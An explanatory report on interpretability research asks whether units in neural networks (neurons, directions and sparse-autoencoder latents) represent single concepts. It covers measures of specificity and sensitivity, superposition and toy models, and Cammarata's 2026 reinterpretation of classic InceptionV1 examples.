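# Interpretable features in neural networks and the evidence that they are monosemantic

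## Neurons, directions and learned latents: what is being measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are good, but nobody writes down how the resulting network works. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training. Much of their research builds on the observation that some units inside a trained network become active for one thing a person can name, such as a curved edge, a dog's head or text in Arabic script. Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it represents one coherent concept over its whole range of activation, and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

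A "unit" here is anything with a single activation value that a researcher can study on its own, such as a neuron, a direction or a learned latent. How common monosemantic units appear to be depends a good deal on which kind of unit the researcher studies.

### One sentence through a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues. Given "The ferry from Oslo leaves at", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. We'll assume here that each word is one token. The remaining steps are easiest to follow in a very small model, such as the one Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained for *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, but it has only one layer, while large models have dozens.

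The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of 128 numbers. This vector is the starting value of that position's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An attention block then carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "at" can hold something about ferries and Oslo. The MLP, or feed-forward part, which contains the neurons, then processes each position separately.

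*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes many inputs and outputs one number. Bricken and colleagues' model has 512 neurons. Each multiplies the 128 incoming numbers by its own weights, sums the results, adds a constant (its bias) and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation. A token's activation vector is the list of all 512 activations at that token's position.

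*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's output as its activation times a fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its probability, relative to every other token's, by about 2.7. So a neuron that is active on the token "at", and whose output vector raises the logits of "noon" and "midnight", makes those two continuations more likely.

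Most recent models use a slightly different neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other. When the product is negative, the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Some studies therefore count the two signs separately, as two neuron poles.

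*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of why both the sign of a neuron's activation and its effect on the output matter. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" through its negative activations, both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who recorded only when the neuron is active would see two unrelated subjects and could miss that it promotes the same name for both. The automated description of its activity does not mention John.

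### From neurons to directions

The simplest way to get a single number from an activation vector is to read off one neuron, but several neurons can also be combined. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, which is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. In a layer of 512 neurons, the individual neurons are 512 of infinitely many directions. They are arguably special because the ReLU acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such step, and researchers mostly study directions there.

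Bricken and colleagues found a direction in their small model that is active on Arabic script and that could be missed by examining neurons one at a time. The direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on at least 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. The neuron whose activity follows the direction most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When the team searched each neuron's twenty strongest examples for Arabic script, they found only one such example, for one neuron.

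Activation space contains infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to study. If they already have a concept in mind and text labelled for it, they can train a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression that predicts the label from the activations. A probe cannot find concepts that nobody thought to label, so researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to look for those.

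### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network. Researchers train it, after the language model is finished, to rewrite the model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ the decomposition is

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, the bias, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of $\mathbf{d}_i$ in $\mathbf{x}$. Each $i$ is one latent, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation. Many papers, including Bricken and colleagues', call latents "features", which confuses a property of the text with a unit in a second network.

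The encoder computes the latent activations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

To compute the activation of latent $i$, the encoder subtracts the bias, takes a weighted sum of the result using row $i$ of the weight matrix $W_e$, adds the latent's own constant from $\mathbf{b}_e$, and sets negative results to zero. A neuron performs the same kind of calculation.

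Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the biases to make the following loss small, on average over the data, where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total latent activation multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

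This example uses an invented layer of three neurons and a bias of (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). Latent 1, for place names, has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and latent 2, for times of day, has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights are (1, 0.5, −1.5) for latent 1 and (−3, 2, −0.25) for latent 2, with no extra constants.

On the token "Oslo" the three neurons have activations (3.1, 4.2, 0.1). Subtracting the bias leaves (3, 4, 0). Latent 1 is then 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, and latent 2 is −9 + 8 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8, 0) by 5 and adding the bias back gives exactly the original activations, (3.1, 4.2, 0.1).

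| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Latent 1 (places) | Latent 2 (times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| "noon" | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0 | 5 |
| "Greenwich", in a clock time | 3.1 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 4 |

Neuron 2 is strongly active for both "Oslo" and "noon", so on its own it looks polysemantic. The latents separate the two.

The penalty is what steers training towards such directions. Suppose the SAE had instead learned one latent pointing along neuron 1 and another along neuron 2. It could still rebuild "Oslo" perfectly, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would then apply to a total of 7 where the single place-name latent costs 5. (The directions must have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by making the directions long and the activations tiny.)

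The encoder gets the "Greenwich" row wrong. Both concepts are present at full strength, so both latents should be 5, but the encoder returns 0.5 and 4. An SAE usually has more latents than the layer has neurons, so no formula can recover every possible combination of latents, just as three equations do not determine four unknowns. Recovery is possible only if few latents are active at a time. Using an SAE on a real language model therefore means assuming that its concepts are that sparse, though Bricken and colleagues point out that the examples researchers do have look very sparse.

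The team trained their own, far larger SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and focused on a run with 4,096. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful algorithm might extract patterns from the activations that the language model itself cannot use.

The loss contains no labels, no human judgement of whether a latent makes sense, and nothing about the model's output, so a low loss does not establish that any latent stands for a concept. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working, found none satisfactory, and relied on a mixture of indicators, including plain inspection. Because training never used a latent's effect on the logits, that effect can serve as a check on the latent's interpretation.

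### Two neurons with several meanings

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Olah and colleagues describe neuron 4e:55 as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Their evidence came partly from feature visualisation, a technique that starts from an arbitrary image and alters it step by step to make the neuron more active. The resulting images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The team concluded that the neuron was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

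Cammarata, a member of that team, has since changed his mind, and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the classic vision examples were errors of interpretation. He now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The digest also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch. If Cammarata is right about the V shape, 4e:55 was always monosemantic, for a concept that nobody had considered.

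A second neuron, from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model, seems harder to defend as monosemantic in this way. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The usual explanation for such mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, much as "Oslo" and "noon" share neuron 2 above.

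This explanation persuaded much of the field to switch from neurons to learned units. Shone and Dunlap note that few current tools work with neurons. Most use SAE latents and similar learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words. But the case for switching is weaker than it looked. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they traced a model's computations directly through its neurons. Researchers who use neurons also don't need a second network, which would add its own errors.

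### Why single meanings would be useful

If each unit in a network has a single meaning, a person can in principle read the network part by part. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambitious version of this hope, which is to read a network like a computer program, with each connection meaning the same thing wherever it operates. Polysemantic units quickly make this difficult. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that one connection is effectively 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

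If each unit had a single meaning, people could also monitor a running model for a particular concept, or change its behaviour predictably by turning one unit up or down. Monitoring the citation-and-Korean neuron would be of little use for detecting either subject. Monitoring already works to some extent with better-chosen units. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to flag harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

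## What counts as a feature, and what counts as one concept

Before calling a unit monosemantic, a researcher needs to know what kind of thing a unit can represent and when what it represents counts as one concept rather than several. The field hasn't settled either question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects that researchers call a "feature", including single neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces a particular behaviour). The paper attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the level at which to analyse a network.

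In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, not the unit that represents it. This definition leaves open which properties qualify.

### Definitions of a feature

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and found that it didn't fit. The amount of cat in an image is a function of the image, but so is the amount of cat plus the amount of car, which they thought was a mixture of two features rather than a feature in its own right. The definition would also make the word "monosemantic" useless, because every unit computes some function of the input and would therefore represent exactly one feature.

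*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature more narrowly, as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. Given the word "dog", a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". This definition excludes properties that nobody understands yet, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a network may detect some of these. They suggest that AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has recognised.

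Bricken and colleagues found that three of their 4,096 latents responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in letters, digits and a few symbols. One responded most strongly to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule until the team noticed that the examples that activated it most strongly decoded to ordinary text. The first clue was the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. If features are properties that people can name, this latent became a feature only when someone decoded the examples, although nothing in the network had changed.

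Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature without mentioning people, as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors seem to appear in all sufficiently sophisticated vision models, so a curve is a feature. They admitted that the definition was slightly circular and weren't strongly attached to it. It is also hard to apply, because there is no obvious size at which a network becomes "sufficiently large". Cammarata trained versions of one image network over a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that smaller versions have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions replace it with neurons for specific cars. Whether "car" is a feature then depends on which network counts as large enough.

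Another common definition is that a feature is a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the SAE's decomposition. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". But the definition is really a claim about how networks store features, and it is far too broad, because there are infinitely many directions and it gives no way to identify the meaningful ones. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. This may be because neurons are no more meaningful than other directions, or because people too easily find meaning in arbitrary directions.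 After other researchers described features that need several dimensions, a July 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team on the Transformer Circuits Thread called the team's own wording about directions confusing.

Many papers use "feature" for whatever an SAE learns. This produces a definite list, but the list changes with the SAE. Bricken and colleagues found one latent specific to base64 in an SAE with 512 latents, three in one with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as fundamental units that do not separate into simpler factors. By that standard, the single base64 latent was not a feature, and the three that replaced it may not be either.

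Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited size would return and smaller ones summarise. They also concede that asking for the correct number of features may not be a well-posed question. A January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread reported more interpretable latents, but no clear evidence that they were the true features rather than a useful abstraction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* contrasts this position with causal representation learning, a field that assumes certain underlying factors generated the data. Researchers could check latents against those factors if they knew them, but nobody knows them for ordinary text.

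Tigges and colleagues start instead from a neuron's computational role. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output, and they treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. Classifying one neuron this way requires analysing a good part of the network. The approach also needs its own rule for when two roles are different. It does not count every neuron as monosemantic, because the team still judges some to be genuinely polysemantic.

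Only the definition based on naming rules out features that humans have no word for. The others allow such features, but researchers can rarely confirm one, because a unit that nobody can describe might represent several things or a single thing that nobody has recognised.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Whichever definition a researcher prefers, testing a unit usually means comparing its activation with the presence of some concept. Let $a_u$ be the activation of unit $u$ on a token drawn at random from a collection of text, $c$ a concept and $t$ a threshold. Then

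$$\text{specificity} = P(c \mid a_u > t), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(a_u > t \mid c)$$

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the unit is active, and sensitivity is how often the unit is active when the concept is present. (In medicine "specificity" means something else, namely the chance that a test comes back negative for a healthy person. The quantity here is what machine-learning researchers call precision.) Bayes' theorem connects the two:

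$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{specificity} \times \frac{P(a_u > t)}{P(c)}$$

One consequence is that a unit that is active more often than its concept occurs can't have perfect specificity for it.

A latent's specificity is informative only when compared with the concept's base rate. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens in the training text that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent is active, which is about 620 times the base rate.

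Monosemanticity depends mainly on specificity. A unit that responded to half of all Arabic text and nothing else would be an unreliable detector, but it would not mix Arabic with anything else. Looking only at sensitivity is riskier. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) states that part of a model must become active on instances of a concept to represent it. A "coffee" latent that also responds to coffins can meet that condition.

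To test for "one coherent concept over its whole range of activation", the researcher picks a concept and a required share of tokens, say 90%. The unit passes if the concept is present on at least that share of tokens in every band of activation, from barely active to the maximum. Checking each band matters because an average can hide differences between them. The Arabic latent's 81% is an average over its whole range. The share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5, so the latent fails the test unless the researcher sets aside the weaker activations. Raising the activation threshold usually improves specificity, but it can't improve sensitivity, because every token above the higher threshold was already above the lower one.

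One argument for ignoring weak activations, from Bricken and colleagues, is that strong ones matter most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model this follows almost directly, since a latent's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. For deeper models they offer only heuristic arguments. Cammarata adds that weak activations tend to be responses to related things. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Counting those responses would lower the neuron's specificity for "Trump", but it wouldn't show that the neuron responds to unrelated things.

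### The problem of grain

The formulas also need a list of permitted concepts, and the result can depend on that list even more than on the threshold. For example, one neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to a mixture of non-English languages. It could count as responding to one concept if the list includes "foreign text", or to a dozen if the list includes only individual languages.

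Some invented counts show how much this matters. Suppose that 10,000 tokens of text include 1,000 that are not English: 300 Russian, 250 Korean and 450 in other languages. The neuron is active on 500 of the 10,000 tokens: 200 Russian, 150 Korean, 130 in other languages and 20 English.

| Concept | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 40% | 67% |
| Russian or Korean | 70% | 64% |
| Non-English text | 96% | 48% |
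| Any text at all | 100% | 5% |
| The 500 tokens on which the neuron is active | 100% | 100% |

The neuron looks badly polysemantic if the list contains only individual languages, but almost perfectly monosemantic if the list includes "non-English text". Raising the threshold can change the answer again. If only 100 tokens lie above a higher threshold, 90 of them Russian and 10 Korean, specificity for Russian is 90%. Somebody who looked only at the strongest examples would report a Russian neuron, although at that threshold it misses 70% of the Russian text.

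The last row of the table shows why the formulas alone can't settle what counts as one concept. For any unit and any threshold, we can define a "concept" as exactly the tokens on which the unit is active, and it will always score 100% on both measures. Some other criterion therefore has to restrict the list of concepts.

The neuron's output vector is the same whichever language activates it. The tokens it promotes most include Russian and Korean ones, so on a Korean passage it also promotes some Russian tokens, and other parts of the model have to distinguish the languages. This fits the idea that the neuron represents "foreign text" and that other neurons identify the language. Bricken and colleagues favour superposition, in which several languages share the neuron. This would cause little confusion because a passage is normally in one language at a time. Both accounts fit the neuron's activations.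 They differ over whether the model uses "not English" as a concept, or only the separate languages.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the activations of each neuron like this into clusters of similar meaning. This is more informative than giving the neuron a single description, but the number of concepts any clustering method finds depends partly on its rule for how different two groups must be to count as separate.

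Cammarata accepts that his own counts depend on such choices, for instance whether to lump together closely related idioms in two languages, but he doesn't think these choices matter much for interpretability. He thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. That seems right for someone trying to understand how a network learns, but less convincing for someone who wants to build a monitor. The neuron in the table would be quite good for detecting when a text was no longer in English, but nearly useless for finding Korean, which accounts for only 30% of its activity.

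### Why "cats or cars" is not one concept

Hardly anyone would accept "cats or cars" as a single concept, but the "or" can't be the reason, because "parent" means "mother or father" and "non-English text" means text in any one of many languages. Similarity doesn't help much in deciding what counts as one concept, since any two things are similar in some respect.

Tigges and colleagues cite the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued in 1985 that similarity alone doesn't explain what makes a category coherent, and that much of the coherence comes from people's theories about the world. A torch, a tin opener and a bottle of water look nothing alike, but someone preparing for a power cut would put them in the same box. Tigges and colleagues argue that a neuron's inputs may likewise seem unrelated but share a regularity that becomes apparent only when somebody understands the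 computation they support. On this view, "cats or cars" would be one concept if an account of the network gave a reason for grouping them. Cammarata's suggestion that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape is an attempt to give such a reason.

Cammarata also looks for reasons in how a neuron developed during training. One neuron began as a detector of the letters "iy", then also responded to "diy", and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. The "diy" stage explains how the same neuron came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but it is doubtful that this makes them one concept. A board of directors and a wooden board also share a history, yet dictionaries list them as two meanings. The neuron's history shows that the grouping wasn't arbitrary, which is a weaker claim than monosemanticity.

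Such explanations are easy to invent. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Someone looking for a single concept could point out that "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", or that Colorado has tornadoes. But unrelated words can share letters too, as "coffee" and "coffin" share their first four. An explanation of this kind is useful only if it also predicts new cases. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to Vs that belong to neither cats nor cars, and it should ignore cats and cars seen from angles that show no V.

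Researchers will also find more single concepts if they can describe one neuron by its inputs, the next by its outputs and a third by its history than if they must choose one kind of explanation beforehand. A comparison between neurons and latents is fair only if researchers have the same freedom with both.

### Two hard cases: "the" and the Titanic

Bricken and colleagues unexpectedly found hundreds of latents for the word "the", each active in a different context. According to a description by Claude, Anthropic's language model, one is active on "the" especially in writing about materials science. Someone listing concepts would probably not think to include this one.

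A reader who commented online on the paper suggested interpreting the latent by its effect on the model's output. When active, it raises the logits of tokens such as "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering". So it is active when a noun phrase from materials science is likely to come next, and such phrases often begin with "the". The reader also noticed that the latent is sometimes active on "each" and "with" in similar passages. Those activations make sense if the concept is the kind of phrase that comes next, whereas they would be mistakes for a latent that represents the word "the".

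Bricken and colleagues use "the" in physics to explain why a model wouldn't represent "the" and the subject matter separately. They argue that because contributions to the logits add up, separate units would give "magnetic" a score equal to the contribution from "the" plus the contribution from the subject. The subject would contribute just as much after a word that "magnetic" could never follow. A unit for the combination can raise the score only when the word is "the" and the subject is physics.

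But they also consider the possibility that the SAE's sparsity penalty creates these combinations. As with "Oslo" in the earlier example, one latent that points along the combined direction incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. The latent for "the" could therefore have a coherent effect without being a unit that the model itself uses. It would count as a feature if features are whatever an SAE learns, but not if a feature must have no simpler parts.

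Cammarata's Titanic neuron, from a language model, is difficult for a different reason. Its main subject is easy to name, but an automated tool also reported functions that looked unrelated to the ship. These were often places where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the text before each activation. All of these cases lower the neuron's specificity if the concept is "the Titanic", but many stop being exceptions if it is "a boat is about to come up". Some weak activations, such as those on steam engines and other technology of the era, fit neither description very well, so the neuron's specificity still depends on the activation threshold.

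Describing units by their outputs can also treat unrelated concepts as one. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found has a single function by this standard, although a password cracker and a Gospel author have little in common except the name. A neuron that promoted "bank" in passages about rivers and in passages about money would also count as having one function. The method is most reliable in the last layer, where a unit acts on the logits more or less directly. A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the output through later layers, so the tokens that its output vector promotes may be a small part of what it does.

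## Why a unit might carry one concept or several: theory and toy models

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It does not reward a neuron for having a single meaning, so any readable neurons are a by-product. Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which pushes features somewhat toward lining up with individual neurons. But if a network represents more features than it has neurons, they can't all have a neuron to themselves. Superposition is the usual account of how a network represents the extra features, but there are other explanations for polysemantic neurons, and the superposition account drew serious criticism in 2026.

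### The superposition argument

The argument assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction, and several features together as the sum of their directions. Its other premises are that there are more useful features than neurons, that few features are present at any one time, and that a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly orthogonal directions.

The first premise is hard to test because nobody has a list of features to count, but it is plausible for language. Bricken and colleagues' small model has 512 neurons, and knowing about far more people, places, idioms and file formats than that would help a model predict text. A model may not represent everything that would help it, however. Lawrence Chan points out in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* that the world might contain 10 million features while a network with 10,000 dimensions represents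 only ten of them.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number grows exponentially with $d$. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. A standard estimate based on random directions guarantees room for about $e^{d\epsilon^2/4}$ directions with no overlap larger than $\epsilon$. With 4,096 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions, and doubling the dimensions squares the number, to roughly 784 million. With only 512 dimensions, the same formula guarantees fewer than four, which is useless because 512 already fit at exact right angles, so a small network would need larger overlaps.

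Overlapping directions cause what Elhage and colleagues call interference. If the direction for Oslo overlaps slightly with the direction for base64, a passage about Oslo looks as if it contains a little base64. The argument therefore also assumes sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. When $k$ features with random directions are active at full strength, the false signal on any other feature is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, ten active features produce a false signal of about 0.05, which is easy to ignore beside a real signal of 1, but a thousand produce one of about 0.5.

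The assumption that features are directions is also open to question. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested it with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If features are directions, a longer steering vector should produce more of the same behaviour, and the sum of two vectors should produce both behaviours. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different lengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but whose sum steered the model towards an unrelated one. He searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may be unlike anything the model produces on its own, and he accepts that simple steering and linear probes work well. But the experiments make it harder to assume that a direction keeps one meaning at every length.

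### The toy model

To find out whether a network would really learn to store features in this way, Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to check completely. The input $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $n$ invented features. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter vector $\mathbf{h}$ of $m$ numbers, and then rebuild it:

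$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Column $i$ of the weight matrix $W$ is the direction that the network gives to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a bias. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers choose:

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing the $m$ most important features and ignoring the rest, however sparse the features are. The ReLU makes another solution possible, and the smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand.

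A network with a single dimension for two equally important features could give the whole dimension to the first and always output the average value for the second. It could instead give the features opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8, and the network reconstructs the first feature as 0.8 and the second as ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. Errors occur only when both features are active. If their values are 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the network returns 0.3 and 0.

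Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is active. Giving the dimension to one feature leaves an average loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, the variance of the ignored feature. Sharing it between both features leaves an average loss of $p^2/3$. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, and each then has an error equal to the smaller value, whose square is 1/6 on average.

| Chance that a feature is active | Loss if one feature has the dimension | Loss if both share it |
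|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 20% | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing a unit is better when each feature is active less than four sevenths (about 57%) of the time, and about nine times better when each is active 10% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if they have length 1, a fully active feature adds a false signal of about 0.31 to each neighbour. A negative bias can cancel small positive signals, which the ReLU alone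 would let through.

With 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important did so as sparsity increased. Elhage and colleagues also report that small networks can calculate the absolute values of features in superposition, so superposition isn't limited to storage. Their main model, however, applies no activation function to $\mathbf{h}$, which in that respect resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

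### Several meanings without superposition

Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to prevent polysemanticity by designing models without superposition. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several things.

The explanation of this result uses a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never present together, and each is always followed by its own token. The loss is the cross-entropy used to train language models, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

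If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss. In the other three quarters of cases, the best it can do is give three tokens equal probability, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

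A neuron that can only be on or off is most informative when it is on for half of the cases, so whether one feature or a group gives the lower loss depends on how common the features are. If A made up half of the cases and the others a sixth each, a neuron for A alone would have a loss of about 0.55, compared with 0.61 for a neuron for A and B together. But hardly any concept is present in half of all text, so training a language model would usually favour neurons that group concepts.

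This differs from superposition, in which A and B would have different directions and a later layer could distinguish them by reading several neurons. Here they produce exactly the same activation. If the model instead minimised the squared error of its predicted probabilities, both arrangements would score exactly 0.5, so the loss would favour neither. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, but that SAEs, which minimise squared error, can avoid the problem.

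Chan lists three more ways in which neurons could be polysemantic without superposition:

- **Features that don't line up with neurons.** Suppose rain raises the activation of two neurons equally, while snow raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both kinds of weather, although there are only two features and two neurons. Half the sum of the activations gives the rain, and half the difference gives the snow.
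- **Features that aren't directions.** Chan cites work on InceptionV1 in which multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant changed what later layers represented. That shouldn't happen if the constant only makes each feature stronger or weaker.
- **No meaningful features at all.** A network could memorise data in something like a dense code. The third digit of a telephone number helps to identify a great many people, but it doesn't stand for anything they have in common.

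Chan also trained small networks on tasks that could be solved perfectly with one feature per neuron. Even networks wide enough to reach zero loss tended to learn polysemantic solutions, which suggests that training itself contributes to polysemanticity. A reader commented on the post that a unit may track a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. For example, a unit for entropy would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, and would look polysemantic to anyone who had never studied thermodynamics. Chan had no clear demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and still thought that superposition probably caused a substantial fraction of polysemanticity.

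### Cammarata's challenge

The best-known example of superposition in a real network was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues published in 2020. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says they misread it. A car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog-detecting neurons in the next layer. The team concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of these neurons, which later neurons could read back out, but Cammarata says no later neuron reads the combination. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one.

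If Cammarata is right about the later neurons, the example fails, because a network gains nothing by storing a feature that it never retrieves. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes his alternative explanation for why a car would activate dog neurons. His team switched connections off, traced the effects, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. Feature visualisation had produced images of dogs because the training photographs contained far more dogs than cars.

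According to the report, the positive activations of the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, include foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat, while its negative ones include round faces, balls and wheels. The V-shape explanation needed new cases like these to support it.

Cammarata argues more broadly that InceptionV1's later layers were messy because they had trouble learning. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says 99–100% are in the retrained version. Better tools can't fully explain this, because he reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. The percentage depends on his standard for "easily interpretable", and his account of the dog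 neurons shows that a wrong label can look convincing.

He also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. According to 高, he cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information had to pass through those ten neurons. They remained interpretable but became broader. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

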